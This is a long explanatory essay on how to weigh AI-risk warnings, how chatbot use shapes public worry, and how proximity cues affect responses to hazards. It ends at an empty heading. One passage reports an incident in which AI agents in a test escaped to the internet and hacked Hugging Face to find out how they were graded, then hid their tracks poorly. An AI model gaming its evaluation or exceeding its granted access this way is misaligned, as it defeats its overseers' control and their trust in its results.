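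Narayanan and Kapoor recognise two sound ways to estimate a probability: counting past cases, as a car insurer does with accidents, and calculating from a precise model, as a poker player does from the known contents of the deck. AI catastrophe offers neither past cases nor such a model, which leaves only personal judgement. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that experts' estimates run from effectively zero to 99 percent.

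Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk "speculative" if the true risk may be zero and further research could settle the matter. Their example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers put its chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 at about 2 percent, and further measurements then resolved the uncertainty. Nuclear war is different because it depends on decisions that nobody has made yet, so more observation would not settle whether it will happen.

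The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that anyone can set speculative risks apart and then give them low priority. The asteroid case supports this objection. Astronomers responded to a 2 percent chance of impact by measuring until they had an answer, and they knew which measurements they needed. AI researchers have not agreed on equivalent measurements. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to fund research that would reduce the uncertainty, so the two sides disagree mostly about what to do in the meantime.

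**Repeated alarms.** Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, points out that little in the September 2026 warnings was new. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had made similar claims in a 2014 book, and Stephen Hawking had made them often. Ball was dismayed that most journalists assumed the people building AI must know best and did not ask where the claims came from. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, counts at least one wave of alarm a year since the pause letter.

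Precautions can themselves do harm. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software because it feared that criminals would use it to hide their messages, and it opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and government decisions later removed the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan used this history in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* to argue against confining powerful AI to a few approved companies. They wrote that freely available models were only months behind the best ones, so restrictions would delay access only briefly and could deprive the public of useful tools.

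They prefer what they call resilience, which means making society better able to withstand harm from any source. For example, governments could help hospitals and power grid operators find their security flaws, or screen orders for synthetic DNA more carefully.

One mistaken precaution does not show that precaution is usually mistaken. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves mention that after dynamite appeared, people accepted more government surveillance to deal with terrorists. Their argument also applies mainly to bans and licences. They favour transparency and outside audits, so this part of it is not a reason to reject the independent safety standards that most Americans told pollsters they wanted.

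Many AI researchers share some of these doubts. Field surveyed 111 of them, mostly academics, though only about one in ten of those invited took part. Forty-three percent agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, yet 77 percent said technical researchers should be concerned about such risks, so at least a fifth agreed with both. Researchers who were less concerned also tended to know less about the main ideas in AI safety. Ignorance may make people sceptical, but people who find an argument unconvincing also have less reason to study it.

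### How far a warning should move a listener

Even a listener who accepts much of the sceptics' case should pay some attention to a warning. Bayes's rule shows how much. Suppose she puts the chance that a danger is real at 5 percent, and then hears a warning from someone who would warn 90 percent of the time if the danger were real and 60 percent of the time if it were not. Her new estimate should be

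(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.6) ≈ 7 percent.

If the sender would warn only 10 percent of the time when there was no danger, it should be

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 32 percent.

If 50 of 1,000 such situations are dangerous, each sender warns in 45 of those 50. The first also warns in 570 of the 950 safe situations, and the second in 95. The first sender's warnings are therefore right 45 times in 615, and the second's 45 times in 140.

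Someone can warn honestly and still give listeners little new information. A researcher who became convinced ten years ago that AI would end in disaster would probably warn about it this year whatever recent research had found. Dario Amodei's long record of concern is good evidence of his honesty, but it also makes his 2026 warnings less informative, because he might well have given them anyway. A listener learns more when someone who used to be reassuring changes their mind, or when the person warning describes an observation that would be unlikely if AI were safe.

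Sceptics and their opponents can agree on this arithmetic and still disagree about the danger, because Bayes's rule does not supply the starting probability. A listener who starts at 0.1 percent should move only to 0.9 percent after a warning from the more selective sender. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that nobody has a sound basis for starting at 5 percent rather than 0.1 percent.

Under the cost-loss rule, even a 7 percent chance can justify an expensive precaution if the loss would be large enough, and here it would be enormous. A listener can therefore doubt the warning and still support substantial precautions. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this calculation fails for AI because nobody can reliably estimate the costs, and a restriction might even increase the risk.

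### The record of past warnings

Jones lists earlier alarms about lost jobs, unimaginable risks and loss of control, and concludes, "None of that has come to pass." Some of his other examples are weak evidence about warnings because they were optimistic predictions. Bill Gates's promise to end spam and Mark Zuckerberg's hopes for the metaverse show only that technology executives can be bad forecasters.

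The table sorts some of the best-known AI warnings by how they stood in early December 2026.

| Warning | What the sender expected | By when | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on its model GPT-2, February 2019 | People could use it for fake news, impersonation and spam | No date | False for GPT-2 |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Possible propaganda, job losses and loss of control | No date | Not yet due |
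| Extinction statement, May 2023 | A risk of human extinction | No date | Not yet due |
| Marcus on elections, June 2023 | The best spreaders of disinformation would win | Short term | False so far |
| Intelligence agencies on cyberattack, June 2026 | AI would transform attack and defence | Months | Fulfilled in part |
| Coxon on extinction, September 2026 | AI could kill everyone | End of the decade | Not yet due |
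| UK cyber agency on incidents, November 2026 | A possible unprecedented rise | Coming months | Not yet due |

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could write fairly convincing paragraphs. It published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. It said it was not sure this was the right decision. OpenAI then released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse.

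OpenAI's caution probably did not avert a disaster. Two computer science graduates had published their own copy of the model in August, and the full release brought no obvious wave of harm. The warning was a modest false alarm about GPT-2 itself. The broader concern was sounder, because since 2024 OpenAI has reported banning propagandists who used its later models. Whether people judge the warning wrong or early depends on whether they think it was about one model or a kind of technology.

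A 2023 letter organised by the Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The six months was the length of the proposed pause, though people sometimes treat it as a deadline for disaster. The letter mostly posed questions, such as whether to risk losing control of civilisation. The companies did not pause, and they went on to train much more powerful models without a catastrophe, so a pause cannot be the reason none occurred. This is some evidence against anyone who expected GPT-4's immediate successors to cause a catastrophe, but the signers had not committed themselves to that prediction.

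The extinction statement was a one-sentence call to treat the risk as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It gave no probability or date.

Some of the sceptics' own warnings have also done badly. In June 2023 Marcus said that elections would "be won by people who are better at spreading disinformation", according to Briefly's *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*. Two years later, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) counted election manipulation among the widely predicted AI risks that had not materialised.

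**Loss of control.** Jones's claim that none of the warnings has come true is too strong here. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, describe how hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents got access to the internet during a test and then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how they were being graded. Researchers had warned for years that AI systems might pursue a goal by means their makers never intended, and this has now happened on a small scale.

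Kapoor and Narayanan regard the episode mainly as a security failure that known methods would have prevented. They also find it somewhat reassuring, because the agents were bad at hiding their tracks and people noticed while the agents were still far from causing serious harm. But this reassurance comes only from incidents that people noticed, and they would have missed any agents that hid their tracks well.

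### Cyberattack, the best-tested warning

According to CTech (2023), Marcus predicted in May 2023 that AI would increase cybercrime, but he set no date. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform both attack and defence, and gave a timeframe: "The timeline is not years, it is months". *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months* (Martin, 2026) quotes this alert and a similar warning that Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gave on 3 November.

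At that point, software makers were finding and fixing far more flaws than before, but experts had not seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited them. A few days earlier, Mowshowitz (2026) had written in *AI #192* that most of the important recent hacks were the work of friendly testers and had done no major damage. He did not expect that luck to last, so he had no reason to play down the harm.

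On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October (Newsweek). The NCSC also wrote that month of a "major step change" in AI's ability to attack computer systems.

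The June warning has therefore come true at least in part, within the months its senders gave. This is the clearest success in the record, although the NCSC was partly judging its own warnings, since it both issued warnings and reported the rise. It will take longer to establish whether the rise is "unprecedented", as Horne feared.

The details also give the sceptics some support. The NCSC said that attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness, and that their AI tools gave them no abilities a typical attacker lacked. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent versions of familiar ones. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to cause harm in roughly this way, and better basic security is the kind of remedy they recommend. But in September they conceded that they had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity, and had been too confident that AI companies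 would take basic precautions.

Cyberattacks are also the most plausible case of harm that warnings helped to prevent. Horne said that developers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month. Some of those fixes must have prevented attacks. But, as with a successful evacuation, nobody can count the harm avoided, or tell how many flaws developers would have fixed without a warning. An averted disaster looks much like a false alarm, so the record probably makes people who warn look somewhat worse than they deserve.

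### Capability and harm

People who warn about AI have predicted its capabilities better than its effects on society. Williams cites a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters, forecasters with a proven record of accuracy, gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved one in July 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, wrote a scenario in 2021 of AI's development up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call his technical predictions "eerily accurate", but they say his predictions about social effects were mostly wrong even about the direction of change, and that he conceded this.

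These are only a few forecasts, and people may remember Kokotajlo's scenario because it proved accurate. Still, they suggest that listeners have good reason to take such forecasters seriously when they say AI will soon be much more capable, and more reason to discount what they say will follow. The cyberattack warnings were unusual in being largely right about both the capabilities and their effects, perhaps because criminals can do damage with a new tool without waiting for an organisation to adopt it.

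Williams is sceptical that superintelligence is imminent, but says he knows of no decisive argument for that scepticism. He therefore thinks governments should plan for the possibility that the warnings are right.

### Why a date matters

"It has not happened yet" is a good objection to some warnings and a poor one to others. Suppose a listener gives a 20 percent chance to a theory that AI will cause a catastrophe, and three years then pass quietly. If the theory gave an 80 percent chance of catastrophe within those three years, it made a quiet period unlikely, and her confidence in it should fall to

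(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 5 percent.

If the theory instead says that the catastrophe is equally likely to come at any time in the next 100 years, there was a 97 percent chance that the first three would be quiet. Her confidence should hardly move:

(0.2 × 0.97) / (0.2 × 0.97 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 19.5 percent.

The absence of a catastrophe since 2023 is therefore little evidence for or against the extinction statement. Sceptics who count the statement as a failed prediction are mistaken, because it set no deadline.

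But the signers of an undated warning cannot claim credit for it either. A sender earns credit by predicting something that would probably not have happened if they were wrong. If Sergeant Finley had forecast only that each of his eighteen regions would have a tornado some day, he would probably have been right about most of them, but nobody would have learned when to take shelter. An undated warning that is also vague is even harder to judge, because its supporters can say that almost any later harm is the start of what they predicted.

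A forecast with a date is still hard to test if its stated probability is low. Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who backed Coxon, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent. An estimate of exactly 10 percent would imply a 90 percent chance that this does not happen. Suppose a listener is evenly split between that estimate and a sceptic's 0.1 percent. If AI has not killed everyone by September 2036, she should still give the 10 percent estimate a 47 percent chance of being the better one. Coxon's statement that AI "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade is even harder to test, because it includes no probability.

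A warning of extinction also has the problem that nobody would survive to confirm it, even if it gave a date. People who issue such warnings therefore have to earn credit through smaller predictions along the way. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* makes one, warning that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. By the end of 2028, people should be able to check whether such attacks took place. Sceptics can make testable predictions too. Narayanan and Kapoor say they have tried to make predictions that could reveal whether AI is behaving like a normal technology, and their admission about cybersecurity shows that they are willing to acknowledge when a prediction fails.

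## Does using weaker AI tools make people think AI is less dangerous?

Most people know AI through consumer tools, such as free chatbots and search summaries. People who warn about AI are mostly thinking of frontier models, the most capable ones that exist, whether or not they have been released. If people judge AI by what they have used, as residents of a flood plain judge floods by the ones they remember, a chatbot that fails at simple questions could make a warning of catastrophe sound absurd. But people who think such warnings deserve to be discounted could argue that those who have watched AI fail may know its limits better than those who have only read about it.

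### What the claim says

In April 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, described a growing gap in how people understand AI's capabilities and attributed it to the versions they use and the tasks they use them for. In a comment on Karpathy's post, the programmer Willison (2026) wrote that ChatGPT's voice mode feels as if it "should be the smartest AI but it really isn't", because it ran on a much older and weaker model. When asked for its knowledge cutoff, it gave a date two years in the past.

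Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* similarly argued in July 2026 that people who use frontier models heavily experience AI as a revolution, while the average person experiences it as a smarter search bar and a faster inbox.

Both were writing mainly about how capable people think AI is. To get from there to danger, a person has to take several steps:

1. They use a free or outdated tool and see it make mistakes.
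2. They conclude that AI in general is weak, including frontier models.
3. They expect it to stay weak.
4. They conclude that it can't do great harm.

A weak AI tool reassures people only if it leaves them less worried than they would have been without it. Using a free chatbot might leave people less worried than using a frontier agent (a system that carries out long tasks on a computer by itself) but more worried than using no AI at all.

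### How wide the gap is

In February 2026 the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report in *What do Americans think AI is?* that 51 percent did not use chatbots at all, and only 18 percent were very or extremely confident in using them. Thirty-six percent said they interacted with some kind of AI several times a day or more, and 34 percent did so less often than several times a week. Asked what technology AI first brought to mind, about three in ten mentioned chatbots, and 8 percent mentioned robots or science fiction.

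The half of adults who use no chatbot can't have been reassured by using one, though they may have seen a friend use one or met AI in search results without noticing. Many of them are worried. In September, 73 percent of Americans told pollsters they were concerned about AI and human survival. If chatbot use had not changed much since February, at least 24 percent of adults were concerned and did not use a chatbot.

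Few people who use AI chatbots pay for them. Axios reports that OpenAI had more than 50 million paying subscribers among more than 900 million weekly users, or about one in eighteen. Even fewer people use its agents. *GPT-6免费开放，重置额度+1* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI counted 40 million active users of its coding and work tools in October. More than 1.2 billion people used ChatGPT each week at the time. The two figures may cover different periods, but they suggest that about one user in thirty had tried an agent recently.

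Free and paying users also get different models. Sources describe the arrangements in place in May (NDTV), August (OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, 2026) and October (News Wire's *OpenAI brings GPT-6 to free ChatGPT users in New Zealand*, 2026).

| 2026 | Free ChatGPT users | Paying users |
|---|---|---|
| May | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.5 |
| August | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| October | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol |

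For ordinary questions, a model's age seems to affect its accuracy more than its price does. OpenAI tested its August models on financial, medical and legal questions that required factual detail. Compared with GPT-5.5 Instant, the old free model, answers with at least one factual error were 62 percent less common with the new free model and 68 percent less common with the paid one. Someone who tried ChatGPT in the spring and gave up would therefore have a more outdated impression than someone who kept using the free version. The test was OpenAI's own, and it covered facts rather than long or difficult tasks.

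For *AI conversation audit*, Scherr (2026) generated 1,320 simulated health conversations with an old free model and two newer ones, and measured their style with software. The newer models wrote longer and more readable answers, but the old one was warmer, and the software detected less bias in its answers. No people rated the answers and Scherr did not check their accuracy, so the warmer answers may still have been worse. But the results suggest that someone chatting about their health could easily fail to notice which model was more capable.

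The gap is much wider on hard technical work. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*. A free user who asks for a recipe or a polite email does not see that kind of ability. Even people who pay cannot use some models. In July, Anthropic still limited its powerful Mythos model to a small number of trusted organisations, according to Axios.

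Some of this gap closes quickly. OpenAI later described a newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, as nearly as intelligent as Astra at a fifth of the standard price for developers. But cheaper access will not change people's impressions if they have nothing difficult to ask. OpenAI has talked of a "capability gap" between what models can do and what people do with them. The technology analyst Benedict Evans, whom Willison quoted in February, suspected that this was a way to avoid admitting that many people had little use for the product. If he is right, those people have correctly judged what AI does for them, which is a separate question from what a hacker could do with it.

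### From one mistake to a judgement about all AI

There is some experimental evidence for the second step, in which people see AI make a mistake and form a low opinion of AI in general. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) found that people judge AI by what humans find easy or hard, so they treat a failure at an easy task as strong evidence that AI performs badly overall. But AI often fails at tasks people find easy, such as counting the letters in a word, while succeeding at tasks they find hard.

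The same habit can also lead people who use weak tools to overrate AI. Dreyfuss and Raux expected people to infer a lot from AI's success at tasks that humans find difficult, so a free chatbot that explains a legal contract might make AI seem more capable than it is.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller reaction to mistakes in an experiment with real money. 577 US adults saw an AI tool draw ten diagrams and get one, three or five wrong. They then stated how much they would pay to use the tool on a new diagram, knowing they would earn 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

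Those bids fell less than the errors would justify. A person who expects success with probability *q* and cares only about the average payoff should bid 50*q* cents, which is 45 cents if the tool fails one time in ten and 25 cents if it fails half the time. The difference is 20 cents, but the actual bids differed by only 6 cents. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so the failure rate they had seen only roughly indicated their own chances of success. Still, people who had watched the tool fail at half its tasks placed considerable value on it.

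Anthis and colleagues expected errors on easy diagrams to do more damage than errors on hard ones. The average bid was 23 cents for errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents for errors on hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Errors on easy diagrams did lower people's expectations of AI slightly more on a questionnaire, so such errors may affect what people say about AI more than whether they use it.

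People can also doubt an answer without changing their opinion of the tool. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested software that flags risks in people's own chatbot conversations. Participants came to think the chatbot's answers were less correct, but their overall trust in chatbots hardly changed. If people rarely apply their doubts about an answer to the chatbot that gave it, they may also not apply them to frontier models they have never used.

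### Three beliefs that surveys mix

Even someone who does conclude that AI is weak may not conclude that it is safe. Surveys often ask about "concern" or "attitudes", which can combine at least three beliefs:

| Belief | A question that measures it | What seeing mistakes might do |
|---|---|---|
| AI is capable | Does AI do this job better or worse than a person? | Weaken the belief |
| AI is doing harm now | Does AI do more harm than good? | Strengthen it |
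| AI could become catastrophic | Could future AI threaten human survival? | Either |

A patient who gets dangerous advice from a chatbot has reason to think AI is both less capable and more harmful than they had assumed. Whether they then worry more or less about an AI catastrophe depends on the kind they imagine. The experience may ease fears of a machine clever enough to outwit humanity, but increase fears that a careless government will give an unreliable program control of missiles.

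Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) offers some evidence that the first two beliefs can change independently. A smaller share of Americans in 2026 than in 2023 thought AI does worse than people at several tasks, including driving a car (down seven percentage points) and giving medical advice (down five). Yet the share who thought AI does more harm than good barely changed, going from 40 to 39 percent. Among adults under 30, it rose from 30 to 47 percent.

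The closest direct support for the whole claim comes from *Learning to Prompt in the Classroom to Understand AI Limits* (2023), a pilot in which about 20 students practised giving instructions to ChatGPT. Afterwards they saw AI as less of a threat, both to practical interests such as jobs and to human identity. But the study compared the same students before and after a lesson designed to show them what ChatGPT could not do. They may have felt calmer because they saw its mistakes or because they had mastered something unfamiliar, or they may have given the answers they thought their teachers wanted. ChatGPT's abilities in 2023 are also a poor guide to those of the tools people use now.

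*Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) compared students in university courses who had an AI assistant with a control group. It reports that worry about wrong answers fell more clearly among students with the assistant. Worry about relying on AI too much rose more among those who engaged little with their coursework than among those who used the assistant critically. The same experience could therefore ease one worry and increase another. Both worries concern AI in education, and a student might change their mind about either without reconsidering whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

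Researchers who try AI at work also form mixed impressions of it. In *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026), scientists described their views of AI before and after developing research ideas with it. Their opinions became more differentiated rather than uniformly more favourable, and they were disappointed mostly by the time and effort involved.

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites a comparison in which US voters considered large-scale risks to society from AI both more likely and more serious than AI experts did. The experts presumably had more experience with advanced systems, so if using weak tools were the main influence on how people see the danger, the voters should have been less worried than the experts. But the experts may also have had professional reasons to be optimistic, so their lower estimates don't prove the public wrong.

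### Which failures people notice

Using a chatbot may influence which dangers people think of as well as how much they worry. For *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) asked 960 US adults in August 2025 to imagine using a fictional chatbot called Waso. Each person read one of 24 situations, such as preparing questions for a trivia night. About half then suggested what might go wrong. The rest read about a specific failure, such as Waso insisting that no African country begins with K, and judged how likely something similar was to happen in real life.

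When people had to think of a failure themselves, they mentioned poor-quality output in 28 percent of their answers and invented information in 27 percent. They rarely mentioned malicious use or improper data collection, although both are common in public reports of AI incidents. Li and colleagues conclude that people are more alert to failures they experience directly than to ones that begin with how a company builds or releases a model.

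When people read about AI failures, they rated misuse, such as students handing in essays written by Waso, as more likely than other kinds. So they may accept that misuse is common and still not think of it when they picture AI going wrong.

This is narrower but better support for the experience view than the claim that weak tools reassure people. A user who sees a chatbot make up a country learns to check facts, but doesn't learn that a more capable system might break into a company's computers. So a warning about that has to rely on something other than the user's own experience.

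The study probably exaggerates how much people overlook malicious use, because most of the situations put the reader in the role of Waso's user, and few people imagine themselves as criminals. The participants were also unusually familiar with AI. Ninety-three percent had used at least one AI tool, and 85 percent had used ChatGPT, compared with 34 percent of US adults in a Pew survey that Li and colleagues cite.

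### Use and worry rose together

Americans grew more worried about AI as more of them used it, which suggests that weak tools do not simply reassure people. In Quinnipiac University polls, the share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37 percent in April 2025 to 51 percent in March 2026, while the share who had never used AI fell from 33 to 27 percent. Over the same period, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 to 55 percent.

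Gallup's figures moved the same way between 2025 and 2026, when the share of respondents who saw more harm than good in AI rose from 31 to 39 percent. But that share had fallen from 40 to 31 percent between 2023 and 2025, while AI was also spreading. Whether Gallup's polls show worry rising or falling as AI use grows therefore depends on which years are compared.

A supporter of the claim could also reply that free chatbots became much better between 2025 and 2026, so perhaps the weaker tools reassured people and the stronger ones did not. The national trends can't rule this out. They count against the simple version of the claim, but they don't show that using AI makes anyone more worried.

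They also do not show *who* became worried. Suppose half of adults use AI, and 40 percent of users and 50 percent of non-users expect it to do more harm than good, or 45 percent overall. A year later, after a run of bad news, 60 percent of adults use it, and those shares have risen to 50 and 60 percent. Overall worry has risen to 54 percent along with use, but users are still less worried than non-users.

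Studies that compare individuals tend to find that people who use AI worry about it less. In the survey by Li and colleagues, most people who used no AI had a negative opinion of both its capabilities and its impact, while users were overwhelmingly positive about both. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), members of the public who used generative AI more were less likely to agree that hypothetical AI systems with experiences of their own would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without them.

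The users in Li's survey were calmer about AI but also thought it was more capable, which is the opposite of what we would expect if its weakness had reassured them. They may have been calmer because they found it useful, and many had had good experiences with it.

Worry may also keep people from using AI. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026) draws on surveys from 2023 and 2024 and treats concern about AI's effects on society as a possible reason people use it less. If worried people avoid AI, users will seem less worried than non-users even if using AI doesn't change anyone's fears.

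Knowing about AI seems to go with more concern, even though using it goes with less. In Quinnipiac's March poll, people rated their own knowledge of AI:

| How much people said they knew about AI | Very concerned | Not concerned at all |
|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 50% | 10% |
| A good amount | 39% | 5% |
| Just some | 35% | 7% |
| Hardly anything | 31% | 15% |

The 19-point difference between the top and bottom rows is probably too large to be due to chance, although only about 200 people claimed to know a great deal. Li and colleagues cite an earlier study with a similar contrast, in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw greater risks, while people who had used it tended to recognise its benefits. Reading about AI may make people worry, but people who are already worried may also read more about it.

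*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026), which followed the same people for over a year, reports that 114 people became more dependent on AI by their own account. Their negative attitudes to AI fell from 3.45 to 3.17 on a five-point scale, and their positive attitudes fell from 3.84 to 3.65. Both scores might have fallen because AI's weaknesses disappointed people but also reassured them, or because AI had become an ordinary tool, which people seldom have strong feelings about. Without a similar group who did not use AI, the study can't show whether using it caused these changes.

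People can also have strong positive and negative feelings about AI at the same time. In *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), 77 percent of respondents were enthusiastic about the possible benefits of chatbots and 70 percent were worried about the possible risks, so at least 47 percent were both. A poll that places people on a single scale from positive to negative would not show this overlap.

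### What policymakers use

Officials are often heavy users of AI. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* describes the consultancy Penta Group's survey of 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff, six in ten of whom used AI at least once a day. The most common uses were background research on policy (42 percent), writing and editing (40 percent) and brainstorming (34 percent). Twenty-seven percent said AI informed their perspective on a topic, up from 17 percent in 2025.

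Officials can use AI every day without learning what frontier models can do. A free chatbot and a frontier agent may look much alike when drafting a memo, and a senator's adviser could use AI to draft memos for years without seeing an agent find a flaw in a computer system. Officials may also ask a chatbot to explain a warning about AI, so its explanation could affect their views as well as its mistakes.

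Republican policymakers were more likely than Democratic ones to use AI daily, by 69 percent to 57, and less likely to avoid it altogether in their daily work, by 5 percent to 13. In September, Republican voters were also less likely than Democratic voters to call AI's risks very serious. Using AI may have reassured Republicans, but their views could also reflect their party, whose president called the danger a hoax. Penta's figures on use do not measure what any of these officials think about catastrophe. The next survey could easily include that question, along with questions about which AI tools they use and what for.

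### The experiment that would settle it

Researchers could recruit people who seldom use AI and randomly assign them to use a free chatbot, a frontier agent or neither for a month. The first two groups would need to be given the same varied tasks, such as checking a tenancy agreement, analysing a household's spending and building a small website, because many people choosing their own tasks would probably ask the agent only for simple things such as recipes.

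Everyone would answer the same questions before and after. They would rate what AI can do now, what the best AI can do now, what it will be able to do in five years, how much harm it does today, and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. The answers on catastrophe would distinguish several possibilities:

| Fear of catastrophe after a month | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Lower with the free chatbot than with no tool | Weak tools reassure people |
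| Higher with the agent, no difference between the other two | Strong tools alarm people, and weak ones change nothing |
| Higher with the free chatbot, higher still with the agent | Any use alarms people, and strong tools do so more |
| Lower with both tools than with none | Using AI reassures people, even when it is strong |
| The same in all three groups | The fear comes mostly from elsewhere |

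The answers on capability would show how far people generalize from the free chatbot. Using it might lower their opinion of today's AI but not of AI in five years. Researchers could also tell half of the chatbot group that much stronger models exist. If that removed the effect, people would have been judging frontier models by the chatbot only because they did not know that frontier models were much stronger.

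The experiment could be moderate in size. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, each group needs about 16/*d*² people. Detecting a fairly small difference of 0.2 would therefore require about 400 people per group, or 1,200 across three groups.

Nobody appears to have tested this by randomly giving people weaker or stronger AI tools and then measuring how dangerous they think AI is. Anthis and colleagues randomly assigned error rates, but they measured what people would pay for the tool and what they expected of it, not how dangerous they thought AI was. The course study had a control group, but its questions were about risks in education. The classroom pilot measured students' sense of threat but gave them all the same tool.

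Companies sometimes create a rough substitute for an experiment when they upgrade one group of customers and not another. MacRumors (2026) reported that OpenAI began giving paying users of ChatGPT's chat feature a newer model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 23 November 2026. A pollster who had interviewed the same people before and after the upgrade could compare how views of AI's dangers changed among paying and free users, who would have heard much the same news in between. However, paying users differ from free ones in many ways, and someone who only wanted help with an email might not have noticed the upgrade.

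## Does making a hazard feel close change what people do?

People who issue warnings often try to make the hazard feel closer to their audience. They may name the reader's town, tell a story about someone like the reader, or show a senator an AI system breaking into a computer. Each of these is a proximity cue, meaning anything that makes a hazard seem near in time, place, likelihood or personal relevance.

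These cues are supposed to reduce what psychologists call psychological distance. *Psychological distance and pro-environmental behavior* lists four kinds. A flood expected in 2100 is distant in time, and one in another country is distant in place. A flood that will strike people unlike oneself is socially distant, and one that will probably never happen is hypothetically distant. According to construal level theory, people think about distant things in general terms and near things in concrete detail. Many campaigners have further concluded that people will do more about a hazard once it feels near.

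*"Proximising" climate change reconsidered* argues that, in theory, making climate change feel close should change how people decide whether to act, without necessarily making them more willing to do so. In its two experiments, people who thought about climate change as distant relied more on scepticism when deciding whether to support action, while those who thought about it as near relied more on fear. If so, making a hazard feel close will do little to motivate someone who isn't afraid of it.

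### Emails, house bids and flood maps

A field experiment in Australia found that just naming people's suburb in an email about wildfires made them more likely to click through for more information. Shortly before the 2023 summer wildfire season, a bank emailed 12,985 customers in wildfire-prone areas about protecting their homes, and a randomly chosen half received the version that named their suburb. Nobel and Hiscox (2025), in *Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging*, report that 62 people in this group clicked through, compared with 31 in the other.

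Naming the suburb doubled the response, but the gain was only about one extra click for every 200 emails. Nobody checked whether the people who clicked then cleared their gutters. The name may also have worked by making the email look less like a mass mailing.

The property website Redfin randomly chose which of its 17.5 million users would see the flood risk of each home they looked at. *Expecting Climate Change* (Fairweather, Kahn and colleagues, 2024) tracked these users' searches, bids and purchases. Some users had been looking at very risky homes, with an average score of 8.5 out of 10. According to Pro Builder's *Does Access to Flood-Risk Data Impact Homebuyer Decisions?*, those who were shown the scores then bid on homes averaging 3.9, while those who weren't shown them bid on homes averaging 8.5. Among users who had been looking at safer homes, Redfin found no significant change in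 the risk of the homes they bid on.

Maps had a different effect on people who already lived near the coast. Mildenberger, Marlon and colleagues surveyed residents of four coastal areas of the United States for *Sea-level rise maps can decrease risk perceptions in coastal communities*. Some residents saw an aerial map of the flooding projected for their neighbourhood by 2100, with their own address marked. Those whose homes lay just outside the flood zone became less worried about harm to themselves, by 0.50 points on a four-point scale, which is reasonable given what the map showed. But those whose homes were inside the zone also became less worried, by 0.33 points.

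The distant date cannot fully explain this. When the same researchers told some Californians how rising seas would lengthen their commutes by around the year 2100, their concern rose by 0.23 points. The 2035 Initiative's *Top-down maps of sea-level rise can undermine public concern* suggests that maps draw too much attention to private houses and too little to roads and the local economy. A resident who sees on a map that the water stops two streets from home may not realise that it covers the only road to work.

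House buyers and residents also had different choices. A buyer who learns that a house is likely to flood can easily bid on another one. A resident would have to sell, move or pay for building work, and so has more reason to doubt the map. The two studies also measured different things. The buyers' concern may not have changed at all, and the study of residents did not record what they did.

### What the reviews conclude

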